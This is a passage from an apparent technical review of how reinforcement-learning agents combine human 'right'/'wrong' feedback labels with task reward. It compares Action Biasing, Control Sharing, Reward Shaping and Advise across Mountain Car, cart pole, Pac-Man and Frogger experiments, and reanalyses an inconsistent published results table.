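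The type of learner also matters. Suppose that in some state the labels make the learner take an action worth 20 instead of one worth 80. With a penalty of 1 point and a discount factor of 0.99, Q-learning still values the step into this state at about 78. SARSA, which uses the value of the action taken, values the step at about 19, so it learns to avoid a good state because the labels make it act badly there. The low estimate is accurate in a sense, since the learner does do badly in that state while the labels control its actions. A SARSA learner's action values therefore depend on the labels even though it never adds them to the reward.

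### What fading influence guarantees

With enough time, an Action Biasing learner can recover from any finite set of bad labels. Bianchi and colleagues prove that, in tasks where an action always has the same outcome, the learner's action values converge to the correct ones if the heuristic is bounded and the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Their proof relies on the update not using the heuristic. The heuristic could only do permanent damage by stopping the learner from trying an action, and random moves prevent this because they ignore the heuristic.

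The learner must also be off-policy, like Q-learning, for its values to be correct while the labels still influence its choices. In a task with random outcomes, the learning rate must also shrink at a suitable pace.

Even when the learner's values are correct, the bias could outweigh them and lead it to choose the wrong action, so B has to fade. Once the bias is smaller than the gap between the best and next-best actions in every state, the learner always rates the best action highest. If the person never stops labelling, B may never fall low enough for this to happen.

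Action Biasing can also stop the learner from exploring a labelled state until the bias's influence has faded. Bayesian Q-learning explores by drawing a random value for each action. If these values vary by only tens of points, a bias of 200 points determines which action the learner chooses nearly every time.

The guarantee also sets no limit on how long recovery takes. A run of 300 games may end before the learner has recovered, and the learner can lose many points while recovering. In the earlier example, it lost 840 points through 14 wrong choices, more than a win is worth.

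A faster decay shortens the damage from bad labels but also cuts off good ones. Policy-invariant explicit shaping, which Behboudian and colleagues proposed, resembles Action Biasing, except that it first adds up the advice over future steps. It reduces the advice's weight to zero over a fixed number of attempts. On the two-by-two grid, they tried 5, 10, 20 and 50 attempts. The shortest schedule worked best with the bad adviser and the longest with the good one, so a designer would have to know the quality of the advice beforehand to choose the best number. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises the fixed schedule because it can waste attempts on bad advice and give good advice too few.

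Yu and colleagues gave their learner 2,000 attempts at balancing the pole and reduced B from 1 by 1/2,000 after each attempt, so that it reached zero at the end of the run. When a simulated adviser recommended actions at random on every step, Action Biasing did far worse than plain Q-learning. It still had at least half its initial influence throughout the first thousand attempts.

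## How does Control Sharing work, and how does it fail?

Action Biasing adds the person's marks to the learner's own scores, so experience can still outweigh a label if the gap between two actions is large enough. Control Sharing never adds the two together. In effect, the program tosses a weighted coin at each step to settle who chooses the move:

1. With probability min(B, 1), it takes the action with the highest H in the current state.
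2. Otherwise, it lets the learner choose as usual, including any random moves.
3. Either way, it updates Q from the task's reward.

At B = 0.3 the labels determine 30% of the moves, and at B = 1 or above they determine all of them. The learner also gains experience from moves it did not choose. Knox and Stone first tested the rule in 2010, using a single probability for the whole task. It started at 1, and they multiplied it by 0.98 after each attempt. In runs of 500 attempts, the model of the person's feedback determined about half of the moves after 35 attempts and 1% after about 230.

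### An older method for reusing policies

Knox and Stone later noted that this rule is equivalent to π-reuse, an exploration strategy from *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* by Fernández and Veloso. Their simulated robot had already learned the way to one goal in an office and had to learn the way to another. With probability ψ, it made the move its old policy recommended. Otherwise it chose by its new action values, with some random moves. Control Sharing uses the action with the highest H instead of the old policy's recommendation.

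Influence over the agent's moves fades differently in the two methods. In π-reuse, ψ started at 1 and shrank by 5% at each step of an attempt, so the old policy made most of the early moves but only about one in twenty by step 60. ψ then reset to 1 for the next attempt, so the old policy had as much influence in the last of the 2,000 attempts as in the first.

The robot earned 1 point for reaching the goal, discounted by 5% per step. When the old policy led to a goal in the same room as the new goal, the average score passed 0.15 within 100 attempts and settled around 0.2. With two policies for very different tasks, it stayed below 0.05, which was worse than learning from scratch. Those policies were correct for other goals, so their errors resemble those of a person who is confidently and repeatedly wrong more than those of a person who makes random mistakes.

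*Exploration and Policy Reuse* (2005), an earlier report by Fernández and Veloso, also had the robot follow only its new action values, to test what it had learned. By the end of training, robots that had reused an unsuitable policy did about as well as those that had learned without reusing a policy, although results varied widely between runs. The bad guidance had reduced their reward during training but did little lasting damage, as one would expect if Q never contains the advice.

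π-reuse requires an off-policy learner such as Q-learning. Knox and Stone used SARSA(λ), so their learner's action values also reflected any bad moves that the labels made it take, as they can under Action Biasing.

### Does the influence belong to an action or a state?

Griffith and colleagues write the probability as min(B(s,a), 1), with a separate influence for each action. But the program has to toss the coin before it chooses an action, and it tosses only once per step. Knox and Stone say the influence in Control Sharing cannot be specific to an action, and they track it by state alone.

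One could make the 2013 formula work by using the influence of the action with the highest H. But if the person has marked one of four actions "wrong" and has not labelled the others, the highest H belongs to an unlabelled action. That action's influence is zero, so the learner chooses as usual and the label has no effect. If the influence belongs to the state instead, the same label takes the choice away from the learner. Knox and Stone's version is more workable, so from here on we assume that each state has a single B and that any label given there raises it.

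### Only the order of the labels matters

Control Sharing uses H only to find the highest entry. Multiplying every entry by ten doesn't change which one is highest, so the label size has no effect and the designer has one fewer number to tune. If H is a running sum, a large surplus of "right" labels has no more effect than a small one, whereas under Action Biasing it could produce a bias of thousands of points.

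However, the rule also ignores how much higher the learner's estimate is for one action than for another. In the earlier state, the good action is worth 80 and the bad one 20, but the person has mistakenly marked the good one "wrong" and the bad one "right". At B = 1, the program always takes the bad action. At B = 0.5, it does so half the time, or slightly more if the learner sometimes moves at random.

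Control Sharing sometimes handles mistaken labels better than Action Biasing. If B starts at 1 and loses 0.001 per step, and the state comes up every 50 steps, Control Sharing takes the bad action about 10 times before the influence runs out. Action Biasing took it about 14 times. But Control Sharing does worse if the bad action leads straight into the ghost and is worth 1,000 points less than the good one. With a label size of 100 and B at 1, Action Biasing still takes the good action, because the two mistaken labels together shift the scores by only 200 points. Control Sharing takes the bad action, and can lose 1,000 points each time until the person corrects the labels.

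Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the name "control sharing" for a rule that does include a veto. A person suggests an action, and the program takes the closest match among those that satisfy

Q(s,a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α) · (Q_max − Q_min)

where Q_min and Q_max are the lowest and highest action values in the state, and α sets the tolerance for poor suggestions. If the state above also has an action worth 0, a tolerance of 0.6 rules out everything below 32 points, including the bad action worth 20. A tolerance of 0.8 lowers the bar to 16 and lets it through.

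One test of the rule used a game about landing a spacecraft. One simulated pilot flew optimally except for random moves 30% of the time. Alone, it landed successfully in 15% of attempts and crashed in 70%. With the program's help, it landed in 24% and crashed in 16%. A tolerance of about 0.5 worked best. This setting differs from training with labels because the program could not see the landing site and always needed the pilot. A veto also depends on good action values, so a learner that has barely started may reject good advice.

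### When the only label is "wrong"

A "wrong" label rules out one action but does not identify the best one. Suppose a learner values the four actions in a state at 80, 20, 10 and 0. It tries the last one at random, and the person correctly marks it "wrong". That label raises B to 1, which gives the labels full control over the choice of action, but the three unlabelled actions are tied with a label score of zero.

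Griffith and colleagues don't describe how their program breaks ties. If it picks at random, it takes the best action only a third of the time, and its moves are worth 37 points on average. Without the label, the learner would have taken the action worth 80 on nearly every visit. If the program takes the first tied action on its list, it may keep taking the one worth 10. The program could avoid this loss by choosing the tied action with the highest Q-value, but that would add a step to the published rule.

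A person who labels every move soon resolves the tie. If the person labels only a tenth of the moves, it takes about 20 visits on average before the learner tries the best action and the person marks it "right", assuming the learner follows the labels throughout. A correct label can therefore make the learner worse. This may help explain why Control Sharing's largest losses in Griffith and colleagues' experiments came with rare labels that were all correct.

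The problem doesn't arise in the version that Yu and colleagues use, because there the person recommends a single action.

### Twenty labels and a long silence

With Griffith and colleagues' settings, each label adds 1 to B, so the first label in a state raises the probability of following the labels there to 1. Further labels cannot raise this probability, but they delay when it starts to fall.

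Suppose the person labels moves in one state 20 times in quick succession. B rises to almost 20, while the probability stays at 1. If the program subtracts 0.001 from B at each step, the learner gets no say in that state for the next 19,000 steps, and its full share only after another 1,000. The person has to stay silent about the state all this time, since every new label adds another 1,000 steps. If the program instead removes 0.1% of B at each step, the wait is shorter:

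| Labels in the state | Probability that the labels choose | Steps before it starts to fall, subtracting 0.001 | Steps before it starts to fall, removing 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 4,000 | about 1,600 |
| 20 | 1 | 19,000 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 99,000 | about 4,600 |

If a game lasts 20 steps, a run of 300 games has 6,000 steps. Under subtraction, 20 early labels would then control the state until the run ended.

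Full control does little harm if the labels have identified the best action. But suppose the person labels every move with a consistency of 0.8, H keeps only the latest label, and the program breaks ties at random. The program repeats an action until the person marks it "wrong". Once all four actions are marked "wrong", it picks one at random. It then repeats the best action for five visits on average before the person mistakenly marks it "wrong", and a bad action for 1.25. Since three in four picks land on a bad action, the program takes the best one on only 57% of visits. At a consistency of 0.55, the figure is 29%, compared with 25% for chance. More training doesn't raise either figure while B stays above 1, even if the learner's own values are perfect. A running sum would do better, because repeated labels would eventually give the best action the highest total at any consistency above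 0.5.

Full control in a state (B ≥ 1) also stops exploration there, because the learner makes random moves only when it chooses the action. If the labels never lead to the good action, the learner cannot discover that action's value. Under Action Biasing with ε-greedy selection, random moves continue however large the bias becomes.

In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) similarly point out that a learner that always follows stored advice has no chance to find something better. They argue that a program can identify inaccurate advice only if it already knows the full solution, and so has no need to learn. They therefore use policy reuse and gradually lower the probability of following any advice, whether good or bad. The argument is overstated, since a rough estimate of a person's accuracy might be enough, but it does explain why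 the fading matters so much.

Other versions limit how high B can go. In Yu and colleagues' version, labels don't raise B at all. Knox and Stone capped B at 2 in Mountain Car and at 1 when balancing a pole on a cart. In Mountain Car, the learner starts to regain control once the influence has halved, no matter how many labels the person gave. In the pole task, it starts to do so as soon as the influence begins to fade.

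### Behaviour that is hard to judge

While B is between 0 and 1, control can switch between the two policies at every step. Knox and Stone warn that these abrupt switches can produce erratic behaviour, with good and bad actions close together, which makes it harder for the person to give clear feedback.

In Mountain Car, TAMER spread the credit for each label over roughly three actions. At B = 0.5, there is only a one in four chance that three actions in a row are all chosen from the labels or all chosen by the learner, so most labels would apply to a mixture of the two. If the person presses "wrong" because of one action, the label also counts against the others.

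*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a similar concern with another kind of learner. The theory behind the learner's update rule calls for sampling actions at random, but the learner took the most probable action instead because mixed sequences of actions made it difficult for a trainer to give accurate feedback.

Control Sharing may therefore lower the consistency of the labels it depends on. Griffith and colleagues couldn't have observed this effect in their experiments, because their simulated person judged each move separately and with fixed consistency.

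### One source at a time

Griffith and colleagues blame Control Sharing's worst results on B, which overestimated how much information the labels contained. They add that even if B exactly reflected how likely each source was to be correct, the learner still couldn't use both sources in the same decision.

Yu and colleagues' version of the formula makes this easy to see. They write the combined policy as

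π(s,a)^l · π_H(s,a)^(1−l)

where π is the learner's policy, π_H is the person's, and l is a random number that is always either 0 or 1. Anything raised to the power 0 is 1, so one of the two policies always drops out.

Suppose the learner's experience gives "left" a 50% chance of being the best move, "up" 40% and "right" 10%, while the labels give "right" 50%, "up" 40% and "left" 10%. Advise combines the two policies by multiplying the two probabilities for each move and rescaling the results to add up to 100%, which is valid if the two sources are independent. "Up" then has a 62% chance of being best, and the other two have 19% each. Control Sharing goes left when it follows the learner's experience and right when it follows the labels, so it never goes up unless the learner makes a random move, whatever the value of B.

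## How well do the methods work with a competent trainer?

With a trainer who knows the task, all three methods have beaten an unassisted learner, though Reward Shaping has done so less reliably than the other two. Most of the evidence comes from two studies by Knox and Stone (2010, 2012), both of which used feedback from real people. In most of their experiments, the person had finished training before the learner began to learn from reward.

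### Eight methods on one hill

In 2010, Knox and Stone took models of human feedback, Ĥ, that people had trained with TAMER on Mountain Car. They froze each model and used it to guide a SARSA(λ) learner on the same task. The car loses 1 point per time step until it reaches the goal, so a score of −100 means an attempt took about 100 steps.

The experiments used records from two of 19 trainers. One trainer's model had performed near the middle of the group, and the other's was the best. Each method with an adjustable weight was tested with four to six powers of ten, and the reported results are for the weight that earned the most total reward. The other fading weights shrank by 2% per attempt, as Control Sharing's did. Each result is an average over at least 30 runs of 500 attempts.

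The table gives the results for learners that started with low action values, which suited nearly all of the methods better.

| Method | How it uses Ĥ | Total reward, compared with the unassisted learner |
|---|---|---|
| Action Biasing | Adds it to the action scores when choosing | Highest of all, with both trainers |
| Control Sharing | Sometimes lets it choose the action | Second highest, with both trainers |
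| Reward Shaping | Adds it to the reward | Higher with both trainers |
| Q augmentation | Adds it to the action values when choosing and updating | Higher with both trainers |
| Initial values | Trains Q to match it before learning starts | Not consistently higher |
| Potential | Turns it into a potential for each state | Slightly higher with the best trainer |
| Extra action | Adds the option "do what Ĥ recommends" | Higher with the best trainer, much lower with the typical one |
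| Extra input | Gives it to the learner as one more fact about the situation | Lower with both trainers |

Only Action Biasing and Control Sharing earned more total reward than the best trainer's model did acting alone. This is a hard test because that model plays well from the first attempt, while SARSA(λ) has to learn. Action Biasing earned significantly more over the whole run than Control Sharing, but the two performed about equally well at the end. Knox and Stone suggest that Action Biasing did better because it influences the learner's choices gently, whereas Control Sharing either chooses the action itself or has no effect on the choice.

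The benefit lasted after the guidance had faded. By the last 100 attempts, the weight had fallen to about 0.03% of its starting value, so the learner was acting almost entirely on its own experience. Knox and Stone also tested whether the unassisted learner just needed more time, using ten runs of 1,000 attempts each. At the end it lost 99 or 103 points per attempt, depending on its starting values. Almost all the methods that had beaten it after 500 attempts had already done better than this.

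The weak result for potentials supports the earlier argument that labels don't supply them. Knox and Stone set each state's potential to the highest feedback that Ĥ predicted for any action there. Suppose Ĥ predicts 0.8 for the trainer's favourite action both at the bottom of the valley and near the top. Both places then have the same potential, and without discounting the learner gets no bonus for climbing from one to the other. The trainers had apparently conveyed which action was best in each situation, but not which situations were better to be in. Knox and Stone add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use information about which situations are better.

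### Why good advice made good actions look bad

The starting values had an effect that Knox and Stone had not planned for. They first set every action value to 0, which is optimistic in a task where every attempt loses points. Optimistic values help an unassisted learner because each action it tries turns out worse than expected, so it tries the others. SARSA(λ) on its own earned more total reward with these starting values.

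Suppose the trainer favours pushing right in some situation, and pushing right would reach the goal in 40 steps, so it is worth −40 without discounting. As the guided learner keeps pushing right, its estimate for that action falls from 0 towards −40. It rarely pushes left, so its estimate for pushing left stays near 0. The more closely the learner follows the advice, the worse the advised action looks compared with the others. It can only learn that pushing left is overrated by trying it, which the guidance discourages. When the trainer's influence fades, the learner's values favour the actions the trainer opposed.

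Knox and Stone saw this when they examined the action values step by step, and they tried starting the values at about −120 instead. Once the learner has reached the goal a few times, its estimate for pushing right rises from −120 towards −40. Its estimate for pushing left stays near −120, so the learner still prefers to push right after the guidance ends.

The starting value is −120 because a good policy could reach the goal from anywhere in roughly 120 steps. That estimate is pessimistic for a good policy, but not for a bad one. If the advice leads to a route of 200 steps, the estimate for the advised action falls from −120 towards −200, and the learner starts to prefer other actions. A well-chosen starting value therefore offers some protection against very bad advice. It offers none against mediocre advice, because an advised route of 90 steps would look better than an untried one of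 60, which is still valued at −120. To choose the value well, the designer must also already know roughly what a good score is.

With optimistic starting values, Reward Shaping was the only method whose final performance was consistently better than the unassisted learner's. This is probably because its bonuses raise the estimates for advised actions, which offsets some of their fall from those starting values.

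Müller and Kudenko (2025) found a similar sensitivity in later work on potentials, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a learner ideal potentials on a 25-by-25 grid where the only task reward was for reaching the goal. When all action values started at 1, the learner had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps, because it first had to try every action in every state. A pessimistic starting value of −1 also failed, because the learner kept repeating whichever action it tried first. The best starting value was only 0.01 away from zero.

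### A second task and a range of weights

The 2010 study used only one task and reported each method only at its best weight, which a designer would not know beforehand. In 2012, Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with the four most successful methods and added a second task, cart pole, in which the learner earns 1 point for each step it keeps a pole balanced.

The Mountain Car experiment had at least 40 runs, again of 500 attempts each, and the cart pole runs had 150 attempts each. Each method had to pass four tests: it had to beat both the unassisted learner and Ĥ acting alone, in total reward and in performance at the end of the run.

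| Method | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action Biasing | Passed all four tests | Passed all four tests |
| Control Sharing | Passed all four tests | Passed all four tests |
| Q augmentation | Beat the unassisted learner on both measures, and Ĥ alone at the end | Passed all four, but did significantly worse than the two above |
| Reward Shaping | Beat the unassisted learner on both measures, and Ĥ alone at the end | No significant difference from the unassisted learner |

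The cart-pole result for Reward Shaping used the best weight Knox and Stone tried. They also compared the methods across other weights, looking at how badly each did at its worst weight, how wide a range of weights helped, and whether any one weight worked in both tasks. Action Biasing and Control Sharing did better overall than Reward Shaping, but neither was clearly better than the other, so Action Biasing's advantage was less apparent than it had been in 2010.

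Knox and Stone conclude that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the learning update. They found this notable because researchers who wanted to combine human feedback with task reward had mostly proposed Reward Shaping. In their view, Reward Shaping is meant to guide exploration but does so only indirectly, by changing the reward, while Action Biasing and Control Sharing guide it directly.

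The comparison between Action Biasing and Reward Shaping supports this conclusion well, because both used the same Ĥ and a fading weight. Q augmentation changes both the choice of action and the update, and it finished between those two, as expected if the conclusion is right. This is weaker evidence, though, because its weight never faded, which could also explain why it did worse than Action Biasing.

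Both tasks are small, and both studies used the same learning algorithm. Knox and Stone do cite a test by Sridharan in which Action Biasing also improved learning in a third task, a simulated football exercise where three players keep the ball from two others. The broader idea that human feedback is not a task reward has also lasted. A 2026 survey, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, calls it the central theoretical contribution of work on learning from such feedback.

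### Letting the person join in at any time

A weight that shrinks after every attempt makes sense if the person has finished training the agent. If they may step in at any time, the feedback's influence has to rise again when they do, and only in the situations they are commenting on. Knox and Stone built an *eligibility module* to do this.

The module divides the possible situations into overlapping zones. In Mountain Car, a zone covers a range of positions and speeds. Each zone i has an activation, fᵢ, between 0 and 1, which measures how well the current situation fits it. Each also has a trace, eᵢ, between 0 and 1, which records how much recent training the zone has had. The influence is

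β = c · (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The fraction is a weighted average of the traces, with the most weight on those of the zones closest to the current situation. The constant c caps the influence. At each step during training, the program adds 0.2 · fᵢ to each trace, up to a maximum of 1. At all other steps, it multiplies every trace by a number slightly below 1.

Suppose there are three zones, c is 100, and the current situation activates the zones by 1, 0.5 and 0. After one step of training, their traces are 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The average trace, weighted by activation, is (0.2 + 0.05) / 1.5, or about 0.17, so β is about 17. β rises to 50 after three such steps and reaches its maximum of 100 after ten.

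A neighbouring situation might activate the same three zones by 0, 0.5 and 1. After the first three steps of training, β is only 10 in that situation, because the two situations share just the middle zone. In a situation that activates only the third zone, β is still zero, so the learner chooses actions using only its own value estimates.

The gradual rise is a compromise. Knox and Stone wanted the learner to respond quickly, so that the trainer could see the training work. But they also wanted the trainer to be able to judge what the learner already did well, which is impossible if the first button press replaces its behaviour. Like B in Griffith and colleagues' version, β does not depend on the trainer's accuracy.

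### Testing feedback during learning

Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) compared Action Biasing with Reward Shaping in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, using an earlier version of the module that raised the traces faster. Two of the researchers trained learners for ten attempts each, starting after 0, 20 or 60 attempts of unassisted learning. They recorded 120 sessions in all.

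Action Biasing did significantly better than the unassisted learner at all three starting times, although the difference for the latest became less certain after a correction for the car's starting positions. Reward Shaping did worse than the unassisted learner, though not always significantly. Its learners improved during training, as those with Action Biasing did, but their performance collapsed within 50 attempts after the trainer stopped, and it took about 100 attempts to recover. In one Reward Shaping session, which the researchers left out of the results, the trainer could not get the car to the goal in 2,500 steps.

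Knox and colleagues explain the delayed collapse by splitting the learner's action value into two parts, one from the task reward and one from the predicted feedback. Reward Shaping adds up both parts over all future steps. This takes time, so the damage appears after the training has ended. Action Biasing counts the predicted feedback for the current step only, which is equivalent to giving it a discount factor of zero.

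The highest weight for Reward Shaping was 10, so at full influence a predicted feedback of 0.1 would cancel the cost of a step. With a prediction of 0.5 on every step and no discounting, a route of 100 steps would earn 400 points and one of 200 steps would earn 800. The influence fell to about a tenth of its starting value over 100 attempts, so roughly a third was left after 50. The learner could therefore still get more reward by taking a longer route when its performance collapsed.

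The 2012 study dropped Reward Shaping from this part of the work and tested Action Biasing and Control Sharing with the newer module. In Mountain Car, the trainer taught the learner for 16 attempts from the start, or for 12 attempts after it had spent 20 on its own. In cart pole, the trainer taught for 12 attempts from the start, or for 8 after the learner had spent 25 on its own. Both methods did better than the unassisted learner in every condition. The lead was least secure for Control Sharing with late training in cart pole, but even there the learner earned almost twice as much reward as the unassisted one.

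Training from the start gave the highest average reward. To see whether learning alone first had helped, Knox and Stone compared learners trained from the start with those trained later, over equally long periods starting when each group's training began. The learners with prior experience did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, despite having received less training.

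These results are only suggestive. Each condition needed its own training sessions, which took about 8 minutes in Mountain Car and 15 in cart pole, so each had only three runs. Knox and Stone say this is too few to show statistical significance. The trainer was one of the two researchers and knew the task and the program. Knox and Stone also argue that the methods would be too brittle for this kind of training without the module, but they did not test them without it.

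### Trainers of unknown accuracy

Neither the 2010 nor the 2012 study varied the error rate of the labels. Comparing a typical trainer with the best of 19 does not isolate the effect of errors, because two people can also differ in how often they comment and which situations they comment on. Knox and Stone do not report how often either trainer's labels agreed with an optimal policy. The methods ranked much the same with both trainers, which suggests that the best methods can tolerate an ordinary trainer's mistakes in Mountain Car. But Knox and Stone used no model from the trainers at the bottom of the group, where TAMER's learners had done worse than SARSA(λ), and in cart pole the only trainer was one of the researchers.

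The 2011 experiment provides a little evidence about flawed feedback. A few sessions produced a model that, acting alone, would have looped forever from certain starting positions. With Action Biasing, these models did almost no damage:

| Attempts before training began | Average score, model always reaches the goal | Average score, model sometimes loops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −98 | −99 |
| 20 | −102 | −103 |
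| 60 | −104 | −103 |

SARSA(λ) could escape from such a loop because every step lost a point and lowered the values of the loop's actions. But a model that loops from a few positions may give good advice almost everywhere else, whereas a trainer with a consistency of 0.55 makes mistakes in every part of the task.

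## What happens when the labels are inconsistent?

Griffith and colleagues used a simulated trainer with a fixed error rate, so they could isolate the effect of mistaken labels, which was not possible in the experiments with human trainers. They compared Reward Shaping, Action Biasing, Control Sharing and Advise with an unassisted learner in Pac-Man and Frogger.

### A trainer with a known error rate

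Before the experiments, a person marked the best action in each state. The program used this list to label the learner's moves "right" or "wrong". The likelihood L set how often it labeled a move, and the consistency C set how often the label was correct. At C = 0.55, 55% of the labels for the best action were "right" and 45% were "wrong", and these percentages were reversed for every other action.

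This scheme needs a single best action in each state, but on an open grid two routes are often equally short. When several actions tied for best, Griffith and colleagues subtracted 10 points from the reward for all but one.

The Pac-Man game is the five-by-five version described earlier. In the four-by-four Frogger, the learner has five actions, because the frog can also stay where it is. The two cars start in random positions, one in each lane, and move one square per time step in a fixed direction. A car that drives off the grid comes back at the start of its lane.

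The underlying learning algorithm in every case was Bayesian Q-learning. The researchers tuned its exploration setting separately for each game, so the unassisted learner was a fairly strong baseline. Each run lasted 300 games, and the published learning curves are averages over 500 runs.

The researchers tuned the three older methods for a trainer who labels every move correctly, then used the same settings with every trainer (b = 1, d = 0.001, and a label size of 100, or 1 for Reward Shaping in Frogger). The experiment therefore tests how these methods perform when a designer prepares for a perfect trainer and gets a poor one. Advise has none of these settings, but it was given the correct value of C.

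### Eight conditions

Each of the two games had four kinds of trainer. The table below gives each learner's total reward over the 300 games relative to the unassisted learner, so the unassisted learner would score 0 and a negative number means the feedback did harm. The published table is inconsistent about two of the trainers, the one with C = 0.55 and the one with L = 0.1, so those rows rest on an inference explained below.

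| Trainer | Game | Action Biasing | Control Sharing | Reward Shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every move, always correctly (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.58 ± 0.02 | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.02 | 0.77 ± 0.02 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 ± 0.05 | 0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.45 ± 0.04 |
| Labels every move, 55% correctly (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.33 ± 0.17 | −2.87 ± 0.12 | −0.47 ± 0.30 | −0.01 ± 0.11 |
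| | Frogger | 0.05 ± 0.06 | −0.32 ± 0.13 | 0 ± 0.08 | 0.02 ± 0.07 |
| Labels one move in ten, always correctly (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.14 ± 0.04 | 0.21 ± 0.05 |
| | Frogger | 0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.02 ± 0.07 | 0.03 ± 0.07 | 0.16 ± 0.06 |
| Labels every other move, 80% correctly (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.25 ± 0.04 | −0.18 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.12 | 0.13 ± 0.08 |
| | Frogger | 0.09 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |

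The unit of these numbers is unclear, although the caption describes them as percentages of the highest possible total reward. A quick crossing in Frogger is worth almost 500 points, so Advise's 0.45 with the perfect trainer would be an advantage of about 2 points a game. That would barely show on a learning curve, yet the researchers say Advise's curve shows it doing much better than the others early on. If the numbers are fractions instead, Control Sharing's −2.87 in Pac-Man would mean scoring nearly 1,500 points a game below the baseline, which is more than the difference between a win and a loss. They might also be fractions of the gap between the baseline and the maximum, but nothing in the caption indicates this. It is safer to use the numbers only to compare methods within a game.

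The number after ± is a standard deviation. If the table averages the same 500 runs as the learning curves, and the deviation measures variation between runs, the averages are accurate to about 0.01 and even small differences are real. But the researchers report no significance tests, so an average smaller than its standard deviation is best read as showing no clear effect.

### Which condition caused the large losses?

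In the table published by Griffith and colleagues, the second pair of columns is headed "Reduced Consistency" but lists L = 0.1 and C = 1.0, which describe rare, perfect labels. The third pair is headed "Reduced Frequency" but lists L = 1.0 and C = 0.55. Their text and figures match the names and values the other way round. The second pair contains nearly all the losses, including the −2.87. If the values are right and the headings are wrong, these losses occurred because the labels were rare, even though all of them were correct.

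The reviews of the paper suggest how the mistake could have happened. One reviewer of Griffith and colleagues' submission noted that the table listed the conditions in a different order from the figures. The reviewer also suggested changing the second heading from "Reduced Feedback" to "Reduced Frequency" for clarity. The researchers replied that they had made the minor text changes. A shorter version of the paper still has a graph labelled "Reduced Feedback" with L = 0.1 and C = 1.0, so the submitted table probably had rare, perfect labels in second place. In the published table, the words in the headings follow the order of the figures, but the L and C values still follow the order of the submission. This explains the contradiction, but it is still unclear whether the results moved with the words or stayed with the values.

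The description of the learning curves favours the words. Griffith and colleagues plotted three conditions with imperfect or rare labels: Frogger with C = 0.55, Pac-Man with L = 0.1, and Pac-Man with the 80% trainer. They write that Action Biasing and Reward Shaping performed "comparably to Advise in two cases" and that Action Biasing did better than Advise in one. It did better with the 80% trainer, by 0.25 to 0.13, which leaves the other two as the comparable cases:

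| Plotted condition | Method | Score if the words are right | Score if the values are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frogger, C = 0.55 | Action Biasing | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| | Reward Shaping | 0 | 0.03 |
| | Advise | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Pac-Man, L = 0.1 | Action Biasing | 0.16 | −0.33 |
| | Reward Shaping | 0.14 | −0.47 |
| | Advise | 0.21 | −0.01 |

The scores are roughly comparable only if the words are right.

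The amount of information in the labels points the same way. Information theory measures this in bits. A label that is always correct settles one yes-or-no question and carries 1 bit, if both answers were equally likely beforehand. A label carries about 0.28 bits at C = 0.8 and only 0.007 at C = 0.55. Multiplying by L gives the average per move. Advise weighs labels by their consistency, so it should gain more from labels that carry more information:

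| Trainer | Bits per move | Advise's gain if the words are right (Pac-Man, Frogger) | Advise's gain if the values are right (Pac-Man, Frogger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1, C = 1 | 1 | 0.77, 0.45 | 0.77, 0.45 |
| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.13, 0.22 | 0.13, 0.22 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1 | 0.10 | 0.21, 0.16 | −0.01, 0.02 |
| L = 1, C = 0.55 | 0.007 | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.21, 0.16 |

If the values were right, Advise would have gained nothing from the rare, perfect labels and a lot from labels that carried about a fourteenth as much information. That is hard to believe, even though bits per move are only a rough guide to what a learner can use.

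The researchers also refer to "column 3" as the most extreme example of reduced consistency blocking learning. This could mean the third column of numbers, which contains the −2.87, or the third condition, a pair of columns where Control Sharing scored 0.01 and 0.02. Those two scores could count as blocked learning, but they would be an odd choice of extreme example given the −2.87.

*Policy-Based Exploration for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, 2020) reprinted the table with the same headings, but Subramanian also co-wrote the 2013 paper, so the reprint doesn't independently confirm either reading. Trusting the words over the printed values still rests on inference, though a fairly strong one. If the words are right, Control Sharing's largest losses came from inconsistent labels, not from rare, correct ones as the printed values suggest. The losses are then no evidence for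 the earlier suggestion that a lone, correct "wrong" did the damage by leaving the other actions tied.

### Harm from labels that are barely better than chance

When the trainer labelled every move and was right 55% of the time, all three methods hurt performance in Pac-Man, Control Sharing by far the most. Because every move gets a label, the labels regain full control of a state each time the learner returns to it. If the feedback table keeps only the latest label, the program does little better than choosing at random, as worked out earlier. The unassisted learner improves over the 300 games, but a learner under Control Sharing can hardly use what it has learned.

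Action Biasing lost much less. A large gap between two action values can still outweigh a mistaken label, at least until labels accumulate.

Reward Shaping's result, −0.47 ± 0.30, has the largest spread in the table. Loops could produce such a spread if only some runs fell into them. The researchers call these results misleading, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

In Frogger, only Control Sharing did clear harm. Reward Shaping scored exactly 0, as one might expect when a label is worth 1 point and a crossing is worth 500. Action Biasing's score of 0.05 is harder to explain, since its label size was 100 in both games. One possible reason is that many bad hops on this small grid end the game at once, so the learner soon rates them hundreds of points below safe ones, and one or two mistaken labels can't outweigh that.

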